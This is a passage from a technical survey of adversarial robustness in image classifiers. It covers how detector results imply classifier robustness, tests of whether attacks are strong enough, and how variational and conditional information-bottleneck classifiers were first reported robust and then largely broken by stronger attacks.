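Results with mathematical guarantees closely fit the factor of two. A certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues has a proven robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, while the best certified classifier in the comparison has 39% at 4/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures are 32% and 33%. Tramèr warns against reading too much into this match. Given unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every point within the budget, so it would not be very surprising if a certified detector beat the best certified classifiers.

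### Whether the classifiers of 2026 change the comparison

Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr's comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers, published between 2018 and 2024, that RobustBench scores at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The most robust, a large WideResNet-94-16 network by Amini and colleagues, has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.3% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks first a network by Bartoldson and colleagues with the same architecture.

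Despite this progress, all but one of the L∞ results in the table still imply higher robust accuracy than existing classifiers achieve. Lee and colleagues' detector implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and the detector of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma implies 80% at 13/255. No classifier on Bunzel's list exceeds 75.3% at 8/255, and a larger budget can only lower that figure. Ma and Liu's detector implies 96% at 2/255, while the highest clean accuracy on the list is 95.2%. The exception is the detector of Roth and colleagues, whose implied accuracy existing classifiers could already match in the original comparison.

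The L2 results are harder to update because RobustBench measures L2 robustness only at a budget of 0.5, but they can be roughly converted to L∞. Each image has 3,072 values, so an L2 budget of 1.45 is enough to change every value by 6.7/255. The classifier implied by Miller and colleagues would therefore have at least 75% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 6.7/255, which is no longer remarkable. But it would also have to resist attacks that concentrate the whole L2 budget on a few pixels, and L∞ scores don't measure that.

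### Testing whether an attack is strong enough

The theorem can show that a result is suspicious, but not which part of the evaluation went wrong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test the attack. The defended network is changed so that every image is certain to have an adversarial version within the budget, and the attack is run to see whether it finds one. If it fails, its failure to find adversarial images for the original network is poor evidence that none exist.

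For each clean image, the test draws random points well inside the budget and others exactly at distance ε. It passes them through the network up to the last layer, then trains a new last layer to put the inner points in one class and the boundary points in another. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every boundary point is an adversarial version of the clean image. Otherwise, the test skips that image. The rest of the network stays the same, so anything in it that obstructs the attack remains.

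The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try about as many random changes as the attack takes steps. If these succeed almost as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. The regular version plants only adversarial images that the detector accepts, which are the kind a real attacker needs. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version, because the detector may reject very little in this artificial task. The inverted version plants images that the detector rejects, and the attack must find one. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both versions.

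Of 13 published defence evaluations, 11 failed a test of whether their attack could find a planted adversarial image. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. One of these two was a classifier by Sarkar and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 60.2%. The original attack found the planted image only 4% of the time, because the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted image every time, and the classifier's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

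The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, set to reject 5% of clean images. The original attack targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced the system's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

An evaluation can pass the test and still be flawed. In one that passed, the researchers had aimed the attack away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's own errors. The test could not reveal this mistake because the modified network labels every clean image correctly. Another flawed evaluation passed because random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

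An attack can break a defence and still fail the test, as four of the stronger attacks did by scoring below 0.95. Their successes were real, but an even stronger attack might have succeeded on more images. The test can also be made harder by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted images, which makes them harder to find. For one defence, this lowered the scores of two weaker attacks, which had left the original network with 32.3% and 8.2% accuracy. The FAB attack, which had left it with 0.7%, still scored 1.0.

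### How the detectors of October 2026 scored

Three recent detection papers include attacks designed to take the detector into account. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's response-profile detector, which compares an image with 70 captions, lost much of its accuracy under such attacks. The table gives its AUROCs in per cent. The standard tests used CLIP with a ViT-B/16 network, and the detector-aware tests used a close variant. "Flow" is the attack that moves pixels.

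| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, detector-aware | STL-10, standard | STL-10, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9 | 82.4 | 98.0 | 86.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.6 | 78.6 | 98.2 | 81.4 |
| Flow | 99.9 | 76.9 | 99.5 | 84.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack that was easiest to detect in the standard test became the hardest once it targeted the detector. Standard results are therefore a poor guide even to which attacks will be hard to detect when they target the detector.

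The attacks on GraphRectify, the detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far transfer between classifiers, maximise

(classifier's loss on the true label) − (detector's loss on the answer "clean").

The attacks reduced the classifiers' accuracy from 85.0% to 9.0%. The detector's AUROC was 83.6% for FGSM, 87.4% for PGD with 20 steps, 88.5% for a version of Carlini-Wagner with 40 steps, and 91.2% for a version of Auto-PGD with 100 steps. Surprisingly, the attacks with more steps were easier to detect. This is probably because the classifier's loss keeps rising after the label has changed, so the extra steps may make the classifier more confident in the wrong label instead of helping the attack evade the detector. An attack that gave more weight to evading the detector might lower these AUROCs.

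GraphRectify's results pass Tramèr's check easily. If half the test images were attacked, its detection accuracy of 70.8% means that the false alarm and miss rates add up to 58.4%. Subtracting that and the 15% clean error from 100% leaves a minimum robust accuracy with detection of about 27% at 8/255. This minimum implies nothing surprising about classifiers, and it is far below the 75.3% that the best CIFAR-10 classifier achieves at the same budget without a detector. However, GraphRectify's figures are averages over three datasets, and its true robust accuracy could be higher than the minimum.

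Zhang and colleagues ran their detector-aware attack for 100 steps. With an L2 budget of 0.1, it fooled the ImageNet classifier on 14.1% of images, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary attack. The simpler detector caught 87.4% of the successful attacks, and the more elaborate one caught 99.0%. This attack targets the margin, but the simpler detector rejects an image if ten attack steps change its label. An attacker could instead look for images on which those ten steps don't change the label, and the inverted test of Zimmermann and colleagues could help show whether an attack does this.

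On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 0.5, the simpler detector caught 98.4% of PGD attacks but rejected 29.8% of clean images. Its robust accuracy with detection therefore can't exceed 70.2%. The 20 classifiers that Bunzel lists for that budget average 76.4% robust accuracy without rejecting any images. Many of those are larger networks, which may explain part of the difference, but the comparison gives no evidence that rejecting images made the task easier.

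### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem sets no limit on computing time. It turns a fast detector into a slow classifier, so a fast and robust detector could exist even if no fast classifier were equally robust. Tramèr doubts that this gap explains the published results. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, and the errors appear on new ones, which suggests that classifiers lack data rather than computing power. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector it came from. Nobody has yet shown how slow computation alone could make a classifier much more robust. This argument rests on current experience, and Tramèr leaves the question open.

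The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The L2 and L∞ norms do, but some other measures of an attack's size do not, such as the area of a square patch placed over part of an image. In a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker could change two opposite corners in two steps, each with a 5-by-5 patch of area 25. The smallest single square that covers both corners is the whole image, with an area of 1,024. The direct distance is therefore far more than 50, the sum of the two steps, so the proof does not apply to patch attacks.

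The theorem also does not apply to natural outliers. Every step of the proof relies on a clean image x that has a correct label and lies within a known distance of the image being tested. Unlike an attacked photograph of a cat, a photograph of a house number has no such original. If the detector rejected the house number, the slow classifier would search the surrounding images for one the detector accepts and, if it found none, choose a label at random.

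The theorem applies formally to detecting attacks but not to detecting OOD images. A detector that catches 99% of attacks at 8/255 with few false alarms implies a highly robust classifier at 4/255, so readers can compare the result with what classifiers have achieved. Catching 99% of house numbers implies nothing about robustness, and such a result may be entirely believable. The limits on OOD detection come instead from learnability, which depends on how the outliers relate to the training images. The theorem still does not apply if a house number is slightly perturbed. The perturbed image has an original within the budget, but the detector should reject that original too, and the theorem counts that rejection as an error.

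## How a stochastic information-bottleneck classifier works

A stochastic information-bottleneck classifier turns each image into a noisy code and predicts the label from the code alone. Its training loss rewards codes that predict the label and penalises any other information about the image. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) proposes that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to attacks and poor at OOD detection because they retain too much information about their training data. If this is right, one change to the loss could help with both problems.

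### Mutual information and the bottleneck objective

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an image X and its code Z, it is

I(X;Z) = E[ log( p(z|x) / p(z) ) ],

where p(z|x) is the distribution of codes for the image x, and p(z) is the average of these distributions over all images. If every image has the same code distribution, the mutual information is zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

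Suppose a dataset has four equally common images, two of cats and two of dogs. A code that identifies the exact image carries log 4 = 1.39 nats about the image, and a code that records only the animal carries log 2 = 0.69 nats. Both codes carry 0.69 nats about the label Y (cat or dog), which equals the label's entropy, H(Y), the amount of information needed to specify the label.

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, is the search for a code that maximises

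I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z).

*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) calls I(Z;Y) the relevance of the code and I(X;Z) its complexity. A larger β penalizes complexity more heavily, which leads to more compression. With β = 0.5, the code that identifies the image scores 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, and the code that records only the animal scores 0.69 − 0.35 = 0.35.

The animal code wins for every β between 0 and 1. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that this happens whenever each image has exactly one correct label. A code made from the image cannot contain more information about the label than about the image, so

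I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y),

and a code that simply copies the label reaches this limit. In theory, then, changing β within this range should not change the best code. It does change the codes that real networks learn, because the networks have limited capacity and their training loss only approximates the objective.

### The VIB loss

Calculating the objective for photographs would require p(z) and p(y|z), which depend on every image the source could produce. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both with approximations that a network can use. Their variational information bottleneck (VIB) has three parts:

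- the encoder, p(z|x), which turns an image into a distribution of codes
- the decoder, q(y|z), which predicts the label from a code
- a model of the average code distribution, r(z), which stands in for p(z)

The derivation relies on the KL divergence, KL[p‖r] = E_p[log(p/r)], which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are the same. Replacing p(y|z) with the decoder can therefore only lower the estimate of relevance, and replacing p(z) with r(z) can only raise the estimate of complexity:

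I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[ log q(y|z) ],

I(X;Z) ≤ E[ log( p(z|x) / r(z) ) ] = average of KL[ p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ].

The data fix H(Y), so training can ignore it. Combining the two bounds and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

L_VIB = average of { E_z[ −log q(y|z) ] + β · KL[ p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ] }.

The part before the plus sign is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over the noise in the code. The KL term increases the loss whenever an image's code distribution differs from the average one.

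### One image through the network

In the MNIST version of Alemi and colleagues, the encoder passes an image's 784 pixel values through two layers of 1,024 units and outputs 512 numbers. Half of them are means, μ, and the network converts the other half into positive standard deviations, σ. It then draws random numbers u from a standard normal distribution and computes the code

z = μ(x) + σ(x) · u.

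The decoder is a single linear layer followed by a softmax. Since u doesn't depend on the network's weights, the gradient can pass through μ and σ, so the network can be trained like an ordinary one.

To show what the noise does, suppose the code is a single number z. The encoder gives a cat image μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8, and the decoder computes the probability of "cat" as 1/(1 + e⁻⁴ᶻ). Three draws of u, −1.2, 0.1 and 0.9, give the codes −0.46, 0.58 and 1.22, which the decoder converts to probabilities of 14%, 91% and 99%. Their average is 68%, and with many more draws it would be about 71%. Decoding the mean, 0.5, without noise gives 88%.

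Korshunova and colleagues call these two ways of predicting stochastic mode and mean mode. Alemi and colleagues average 12 samples on MNIST and report that mean mode made no noticeable difference, but Korshunova and colleagues repeated the experiment and got different results in the two modes. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) uses only the mean at test time. Sampling adds little computation because the large encoder runs once per image and only the small decoder runs again for each sample.

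Attacks need expectation over transformation (EOT) only in stochastic mode, so a robustness figure for one mode is not evidence of robustness in the other.

### The rate

The KL term for a single image is its rate, R. In their 2018 paper on uncertainty, Alemi and colleagues also use it as a score for detecting OOD images. If the code has one number and r(z) is a standard normal distribution, the rate is

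R = ½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ).

For the cat image above, with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8, the rate is ½(0.25 + 0.64 − 1 + 0.446) = 0.17 nats. An image with μ = 3 and σ = 0.3 has a rate of ½(9 + 0.09 − 1 + 2.408) = 5.25 nats. Of that, 4.5 nats come from its mean's distance from zero and 0.75 from its narrow spread. If a code has many independent numbers, their rates add.

A rate of 5.25 nats adds 0.05 to the loss when β = 0.01 and 2.6 when β = 0.5. Guessing between two equally common classes has a cross-entropy of only 0.69, so at β = 0.5 the network would have a lower loss if it ignored the image and guessed. When β = 0, the rate adds nothing to the loss, and σ tends to shrink until the network is almost deterministic, because noise in the code makes labels harder to predict.

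Alemi and colleagues also trained VIB classifiers on features from an existing ImageNet network. Raising β from 0 to 0.01 cut the average rate from over 10,000 bits to about 45 bits and increased accuracy from 78.9% to 80.1%. Even 45 bits is more than the label requires, since 10 bits can specify any of 1,000 classes.

The rate depends on r(z) as well as on the image. Suppose every cat image has μ = 3, every dog image has μ = −3, and σ is always 0.3. The code then contains only the animal's identity, which is 0.69 nats of information, but the average rate is 5.25 nats if r(z) is a standard normal distribution. If r(z) is instead a mixture of two bell curves, one at each mean, the rate falls to 0.69 nats.

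This may explain why VIB can fail at values of β that the theory allows. In the MNIST experiment, where r(z) was a fixed standard normal distribution, the error rate rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. The code then carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. Fischer's VIB classifiers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes, learned r(z) as a mixture of 240 normal distributions. They could still train at the equivalent of β = 0.5, though with lower accuracy than at weaker compression. The networks and images also differed, so r(z) is not the only possible reason.

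### The conditional entropy bottleneck

VIB penalises all the information in the code, including the part that identifies the label. Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) penalises only the rest, I(X;Z|Y), which is what the code reveals about the image beyond its label.

Information can be counted in either order, so

I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y).

The encoder computes the code from the image without using the label, which makes I(Y;Z|X) zero. Therefore

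I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z).

In the example with four images, the code that identifies the exact image has 1.39 − 0.69 = 0.69 nats of this residual information. This is the information needed to tell which of the two cats or two dogs the image shows. The code that records only the animal has no residual information.

The CEB objective is to minimise I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Y;Z), where γ sets the weight on predicting the label. To turn this into a loss, Fischer replaces the single average distribution r(z) with a separate one for each class, r(z|y):

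L_CEB = average of { E_z[ −log q(y|z) ] + e^(−ρ) · KL[ p(z|x) ‖ r(z|y) ] },  with ρ = ln γ.

In the example with means of 3 and −3, each image's code distribution matches its class's, so the penalty is zero. Fischer and Alemi use a simple version in which the noise always has a standard deviation of 1. The KL term is then ½‖f(x) − m_y‖², half the squared distance between the encoder's output f(x) and a learned average m_y for the class. Training this version of a CEB classifier amounts to adding noise to the features and pulling each image's features towards its class average.

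Computing the penalty requires the true label, which is unknown when the classifier is in use. To compute a rate for new images, Fischer trains an ordinary r(z) alongside the CEB classifier, with a separate optimiser so that r(z) does not affect the classifier.

Fischer's target for training is the minimum necessary information point, where

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y).

At this point the code contains everything the image reveals about the label and nothing more. For ten equally common classes with one correct label per image, that information amounts to log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Fischer expects a sufficiently powerful network to reach this point at ρ = 0, and on Fashion-MNIST an estimate of I(X;Z) settled at 2.3 nats for both VIB and CEB. With CEB, the residual information also directly measures how much more the code could be compressed, because the residual's target is zero for any dataset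 of this kind.

Small networks may fail to train at that setting. Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ρ between −1 and 5, and every one with ρ below 1 did no better than chance. Korshunova and colleagues started training with ρ = 100, where there is almost no compression, and lowered it to its target over the first four passes through the data.

CEB usually does better than VIB in Fischer's tests, and Fischer and Alemi describe CEB as a tighter approximation to the bottleneck objective. Geiger and Fischer (2020), in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional*, later showed that neither approximation is tighter in general. They conclude that CEB may be easier to optimise, or may be a good loss for reasons unrelated to the bottleneck.

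### Putting β and ρ on one scale

Papers on these classifiers define β in opposite ways. Alemi and colleagues multiply the complexity by β, so a larger value means more compression. Fischer multiplies the relevance by β, so a larger value means less. Substituting the CEB identity into Fischer's objective connects the two:

I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z) − (1 + γ) I(Y;Z).

Fischer's β is therefore 1 + γ, and the β of Alemi and colleagues is its inverse:

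β = 1/(1 + γ) = 1/(1 + e^ρ).

The table uses this second definition, in which a larger β means more compression.

| ρ | β | Weight on the CEB penalty, e^(−ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

VIB papers mostly use β between 0.001 and 0.1, which corresponds to ρ between 6.9 and 2.2. The conversion is exact for the bottleneck objective but only approximate for trained networks, because VIB and CEB estimate the information differently. Every value of ρ corresponds to a β between 0 and 1, so by the result of Kolchinsky and colleagues they should all lead to the same best code in theory, though practice is far from this.

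### The VUB objective

Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, add a term for the entropy of the decoder's predictions and call the result the variational upper bound (VUB):

L_VUB = L_VIB − average of min{ H(Y), H(q(·|z)) }.

Subtracting the entropy rewards the classifier for being less certain. Ignoring the KL term, the VIB loss with two classes keeps falling as the probability of the correct label approaches 100%, while the VUB loss is lowest when that probability is 78%. With ten classes, the VUB loss is lowest at 48%, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine, so the correct label is still by far the most likely. An older method, the confidence penalty, also subtracts the entropy of the predictions but does not compress the code.

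VUB, the bound described as "tighter" in the paper's title, is tighter than VIB only when VIB leaves out H(Y). The term that VUB subtracts can never exceed H(Y), so putting H(Y) back into VIB would give a bound at least as tight as VUB, with no effect on training. Any advantage of VUB is therefore more likely to come from discouraging overconfidence. In *The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (2025), Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues derive the entropy term differently, from a second bottleneck between the code and the prediction, and give it an adjustable weight λ.

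### Why compression might help against attacks

Alemi and colleagues argue that small, idiosyncratic changes to an image do not pass easily through a noisy code. Suppose an attack moves the mean of a code by 0.2. If σ is 0.8, the distributions before and after the attack almost coincide, with a KL divergence of 0.03 nats, so the decoder receives similar codes. If σ is 0.05, the divergence is 8 nats and the distributions barely overlap. The rate penalty is higher for narrow distributions, so training favors the kind of noise that hides small shifts.

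Some image features, such as a faint texture, may help predict the label but are easy for an attacker to alter. Fischer argues that if compression gives each feature only as much weight in the code as its predictive value justifies, an attacker who relies on a weak feature has to change it a great deal, perhaps by more than the budget allows. Fischer presents this as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

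Compression can't fully explain the robustness that Alemi and colleagues measured on MNIST, because some robustness remained when β was almost zero. They attribute that part to the classifier's roughly quadratic shape, which may resist small changes better than a linear one.

### Why it might not

The bottleneck objective favours features that predict the label, whether or not they are robust. If every cat photograph had a faint pixel pattern that no dog photograph had, a code could record either the pattern or the animal's shape. Each code would carry 0.69 nats about the image and 0.69 nats about the label, so both would score the same on the objective, even though an attacker could erase the pattern with a tiny change to the image.

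VIB and CEB also minimise the loss only at the training images, whereas adversarial training includes perturbed images. Korshunova and colleagues point out that this leaves the decision boundaries free to lie anywhere between the training images. Two classifiers that copy the correct label for every natural image would both reach the lowest possible loss, even if one failed at a distance of 1/255 from every image.

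Mutual information does not depend on distances. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) notes that rescaling the code leaves the classical objective unchanged. The VIB penalty introduces a scale because it compares codes with a fixed or learned distribution r(z), but it does not limit how far a small change in the pixels can move the code.

Korshunova and colleagues tested the idea on a problem with two features, where the right strategy is obvious. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When y = 1, the first feature, x₁, is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the second, x₂, lies between 0 and 1 in 90% of cases and between −1 and 0 in the rest. When y = −1, the signs of both features are reversed.

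The sign of x₁ always gives the label, so the best code would record that sign and ignore x₂. The first feature is also much harder to attack, because a change of 1 can reverse its sign in only 10% of cases but can always put x₂ on the wrong side.

The VIB classifier used x₂ as well as x₁, and adding or subtracting 1 from x₂ was enough to reduce its accuracy. A classifier that computes x₁ + 2x₂, for instance, would give a score of 1.8 to a point with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5. Lowering x₂ by 1 would reduce the score to −0.2 and flip the predicted label. Korshunova and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the classifier's reliance on x₂, including the training algorithm and the approximations in the loss, but do not identify the right one. The noise itself may have contributed. When x₁ is close to zero, noise in the code can easily obscure the sign of x₁, and x₂ then offers a second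 clue that is right 90% of the time.

VIB did better on a second toy problem, by Tsipras and colleagues, where it was more robust than a linear classifier, but only in stochastic mode. In this problem, one feature matches the label 95% of the time, and 100 others each correlate weakly with it, a correlation that an attack with ε = 0.6 can reverse. The information criterion gives little reason to remove the weak features, because their average predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the time, more often than the strong feature does.

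Some researchers have added other terms or training methods to make up for what the bottleneck lacks. The robust information bottleneck of 2019 adds a penalty that encourages the code to change smoothly with the image. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) combines the original objective with distillation from two other networks.

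## Information-bottleneck classifiers under standard attacks

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers at Google found that VIB and CEB classifiers withstood attacks much better than ordinary networks, without training on attacked images. Some CEB classifiers outscored an adversarially trained network. In 2021, a group that included Alexander Alemi, who had co-written two of the earlier papers, ran stronger attacks on similar classifiers, and most of the robustness disappeared.

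### VIB on digits and photographs

Alemi and colleagues trained VIB classifiers on MNIST at several values of β and attacked the first 1,000 test images with FGSM. An ordinary network was about 5% accurate at ε = 0.35 and 1% at ε = 0.5. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised these figures to 16% and 5%. The VIB classifiers did better than both, and their lead tended to grow with β. The published plots show VIB accuracy as a multiple of the comparison network's accuracy, which can make a small gain look large. For example, random guessing would be about 10% accurate, which is ten times the ordinary network's accuracy at ε = 0.5.

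The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the ordinary and dropout networks to 0% accuracy, while VIB classifiers did significantly better over a fairly broad range of β. In a smaller test on ten images of the digit 0, the attack often failed to make the classifier label them as 1s when compression was strong, and when it succeeded, it had to make larger changes to fewer pixels.

The failed attacks are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no distance limit, so it usually fails only when the search runs out of steps or gets stuck. The distances of the successful attacks are more informative, but a poor search can also return larger changes than necessary. To give the attack a less noisy gradient, Alemi and colleagues averaged predictions over 12 draws of the code.

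In the ImageNet experiment, a small VIB classifier with β = 0.01 took its input features from an existing network, Inception-ResNet-v2. An attack meant to make the classifier label photographs "soccer ball" succeeded on 17 of 30. With so few images, the true success rate could plausibly be from 39% to 73%. The same attack always succeeded against the original network and against a version of the small classifier without noise or compression.

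The average L2 change was 43.3 for VIB, 14.4 for the original network and 6.5 for the small classifier without noise. VIB's advantage was about sevenfold over the small classifier but only threefold over the original network. The attack changed the label of all 30 images, so an attacker who accepted any wrong label would have succeeded every time.

### CEB against adversarial training

Fischer compared VIB and CEB on Fashion-MNIST, using PGD to try to make classifiers label other clothes as trousers. The PGD test counted only changes to "trouser" as successes, so making the classifier mistake a shirt for a bag counted as a failed attack. CEB was more robust than VIB at every ρ, and both became more robust as ρ fell. Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on 35.8% of images against CEB with ρ = 0 and on all images against an ordinary network.

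For CIFAR-10, Fischer trained much larger networks and compared them with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The best CEB classifier with ρ = 0 labelled 97.5% of clean images correctly, ten percentage points more than the adversarially trained network. Under PGD with seven steps, it was also more accurate at every L2 budget and at every L∞ budget except those between 2/255 and 7/255. It trailed at 7/255 but led at larger L∞ budgets, so its accuracy fell more slowly as the budget grew. It may have been more robust to large changes, or the attack may have failed to use the larger budget.

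Fischer offered transfer attacks as evidence against gradient masking. Images made to fool either a CEB classifier with ρ = 5 or the adversarially trained network did less damage to the ρ = 0 classifier than white-box PGD did, as the usual check for masking requires.

Passing the check does not rule out masking, because transfer attacks can be weak for other reasons. If the ρ = 5 classifier also had misleading gradients, PGD would have produced poor images from it. The adversarially trained network may have had different weaknesses. Both the white-box attack and the transfer attack can therefore miss adversarial images that a stronger search would find.

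Fischer and Alemi repeated the comparison with 25 CEB classifiers, using a smaller network and 20 steps of PGD. They removed batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales values inside a network, because small CEB classifiers rarely kept more than 10% accuracy under L∞ attacks when they used it. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the classifiers that trained successfully and of the comparison networks.

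| Network | Clean images | L∞ PGD, 8/255 | L2 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with batch normalisation | 97.3 | 0 | 73 |
| Ordinary, without it | 94.4 | 8 | 66 |
| CEB, without it | 93.9–95.1 | Many above the adversarially trained network | Above 80 for the best |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3 | About 46 | 45.7 |

Fischer and Alemi concluded from the L2 results that adversarial training against L∞ attacks had failed to protect the network against other attacks. But the same L2 attack left an undefended network with 66% or 73% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 45.7%. This is suspicious, and the attack may have worked properly only on the adversarially trained network.

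The step size may have contributed. Each step was 4/3 of the budget divided by the number of steps, so 20 steps could move a pixel value by at most 4/3 of the budget in total. If the attack started in the wrong direction, it had little room to reverse.

On ImageNet, CEB with ρ = 2 raised the accuracy of a 152-layer ResNet under targeted PGD from 0.09% to 17.09%. The attack took 20 larger steps within a budget of 16/255 and targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. Most of the 50-layer networks stayed below 1% accuracy, with or without CEB. Random targets make the attack harder to carry out, so accuracy under an untargeted attack could be lower than 17%.

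### The re-evaluation

Korshunova and colleagues first repeated the MNIST experiment with the same kind of VIB network, training ten copies at each value of β. Under FGSM, VIB again did much better than an ordinary network, although it was most robust at β = 0.01 instead of the original 0.1. But its accuracy was still above 10% at ε = 0.5, a budget that lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, so FGSM was failing to find changes that would have fooled the classifier.

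They then attacked the VIB classifiers with β = 0.01 using PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01. At ε = 0.2, accuracy fell to zero as they added random restarts. At ε = 0.1, with enough restarts, VIB was less robust than the ordinary network. Such a large effect from restarts is a sign of gradient masking.

For CIFAR-10, CEB classifiers based on an 18-layer ResNet were attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Each step was 0.007, so the combined length of the steps could reach about 4.5 times the budget. Some ordinary networks with no defence had higher accuracy under attack than the adversarially trained network, which scored 45.8%. A researcher relying on this test would have concluded that ordinary training was a better defence than adversarial training.

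They then used the stronger set of attacks, which combines Auto-PGD on two losses with MultiTargeted. The ordinary networks' scores fell to 0%. These networks had trained for 1,000 passes through the data without regularisation, and their earlier scores probably came from overconfidence, which can stall an attack on the cross-entropy loss.

The best CEB classifier, with ρ = 2, kept 15.8% accuracy under the stronger attacks. Korshunova and colleagues plotted its cross-entropy loss around several test images, including one of a truck, along a random direction and the direction of the worst attack PGD found. Adversarially trained networks usually have smooth loss surfaces that slope towards higher loss. The CEB classifier's surfaces were flat in places, where the gradient gives an attack little information about how to raise the loss. The plots also suggested that the classifier might be robust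 only to perturbations much smaller than 8/255.

CEB training may produce this flatness. Its penalty pulls the features of every truck towards one average, so a small change to a truck image may barely affect the loss until the image approaches a class boundary. The loss would then give the attack little indication that a boundary was near. This explanation is unproven, because PGD also stalled on the ordinary networks, which were trained without this penalty.

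### What remains in dispute

Korshunova and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated the robustness of bottleneck classifiers, but on CIFAR-10 some CEB classifiers were still significantly more robust than the ordinary networks, even under the strongest attacks. Robustness varied greatly between classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and the 15.8% came from the most robust of them. Poor initial weights may explain part of the variation. The attacks may also have worked better on some of these classifiers than on others, in which case the highest scores are the least reliable.

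Even if the 15.8% figure is accurate, it does not support the claim that CEB can match adversarial training, because the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

The re-evaluation tested different networks from those behind the original claim. Fischer's network had 62 layers and used a two-way version of CEB, in which the code also helps to identify the image. Fischer and Alemi used 28 layers and removed batch normalisation, which an 18-layer ResNet of this kind normally includes. Both papers also trained with AutoAugment, which applies a larger set of image changes, while Korshunova and colleagues used only crops and flips. Fischer and Alemi found that larger networks gained more from CEB, so the original classifiers could be more robust than the ones in the re-evaluation.

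But the original scores came from the kind of test that gave undefended networks more than 45.8% when their true robust accuracy was zero. Korshunova and colleagues did not repeat Fischer's transfer attacks, which can't confirm the original scores. Running the full AutoAttack on the original networks would be a better test, because it includes a query-based attack that doesn't need gradients. Fischer and Alemi's classifiers use no noise at test time, which would make the results easier to interpret.

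### A second MNIST test and a reference network

A separate group found the same pattern on MNIST. In *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, Qian, Chen and Huang (2021) trained an ordinary convolutional network and a VIB classifier with β = 0.001, then attacked each with FGSM and 40-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| ε | FGSM, ordinary | FGSM, VIB | PGD, ordinary | PGD, VIB |
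|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.6 | 97.2 | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| 0.10 | 91.0 | 96.5 | 87.4 | 43.3 |
| 0.15 | 89.8 | 95.5 | 64.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.20 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | 86.6 | 88.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

VIB was more accurate than the ordinary network at every budget under FGSM and less accurate at every budget under PGD. At ε = 0.15, FGSM left VIB with 95.5% accuracy and PGD left it with 2.6%. The PGD figure is the reliable one because each successful PGD image is an adversarial image within the budget. The ordinary network's PGD scores may still be too high, because its gradients may also have been misleading. It kept 86.6% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3, while the ordinary network of Alemi and colleagues kept about 5% at ε = 0.35.

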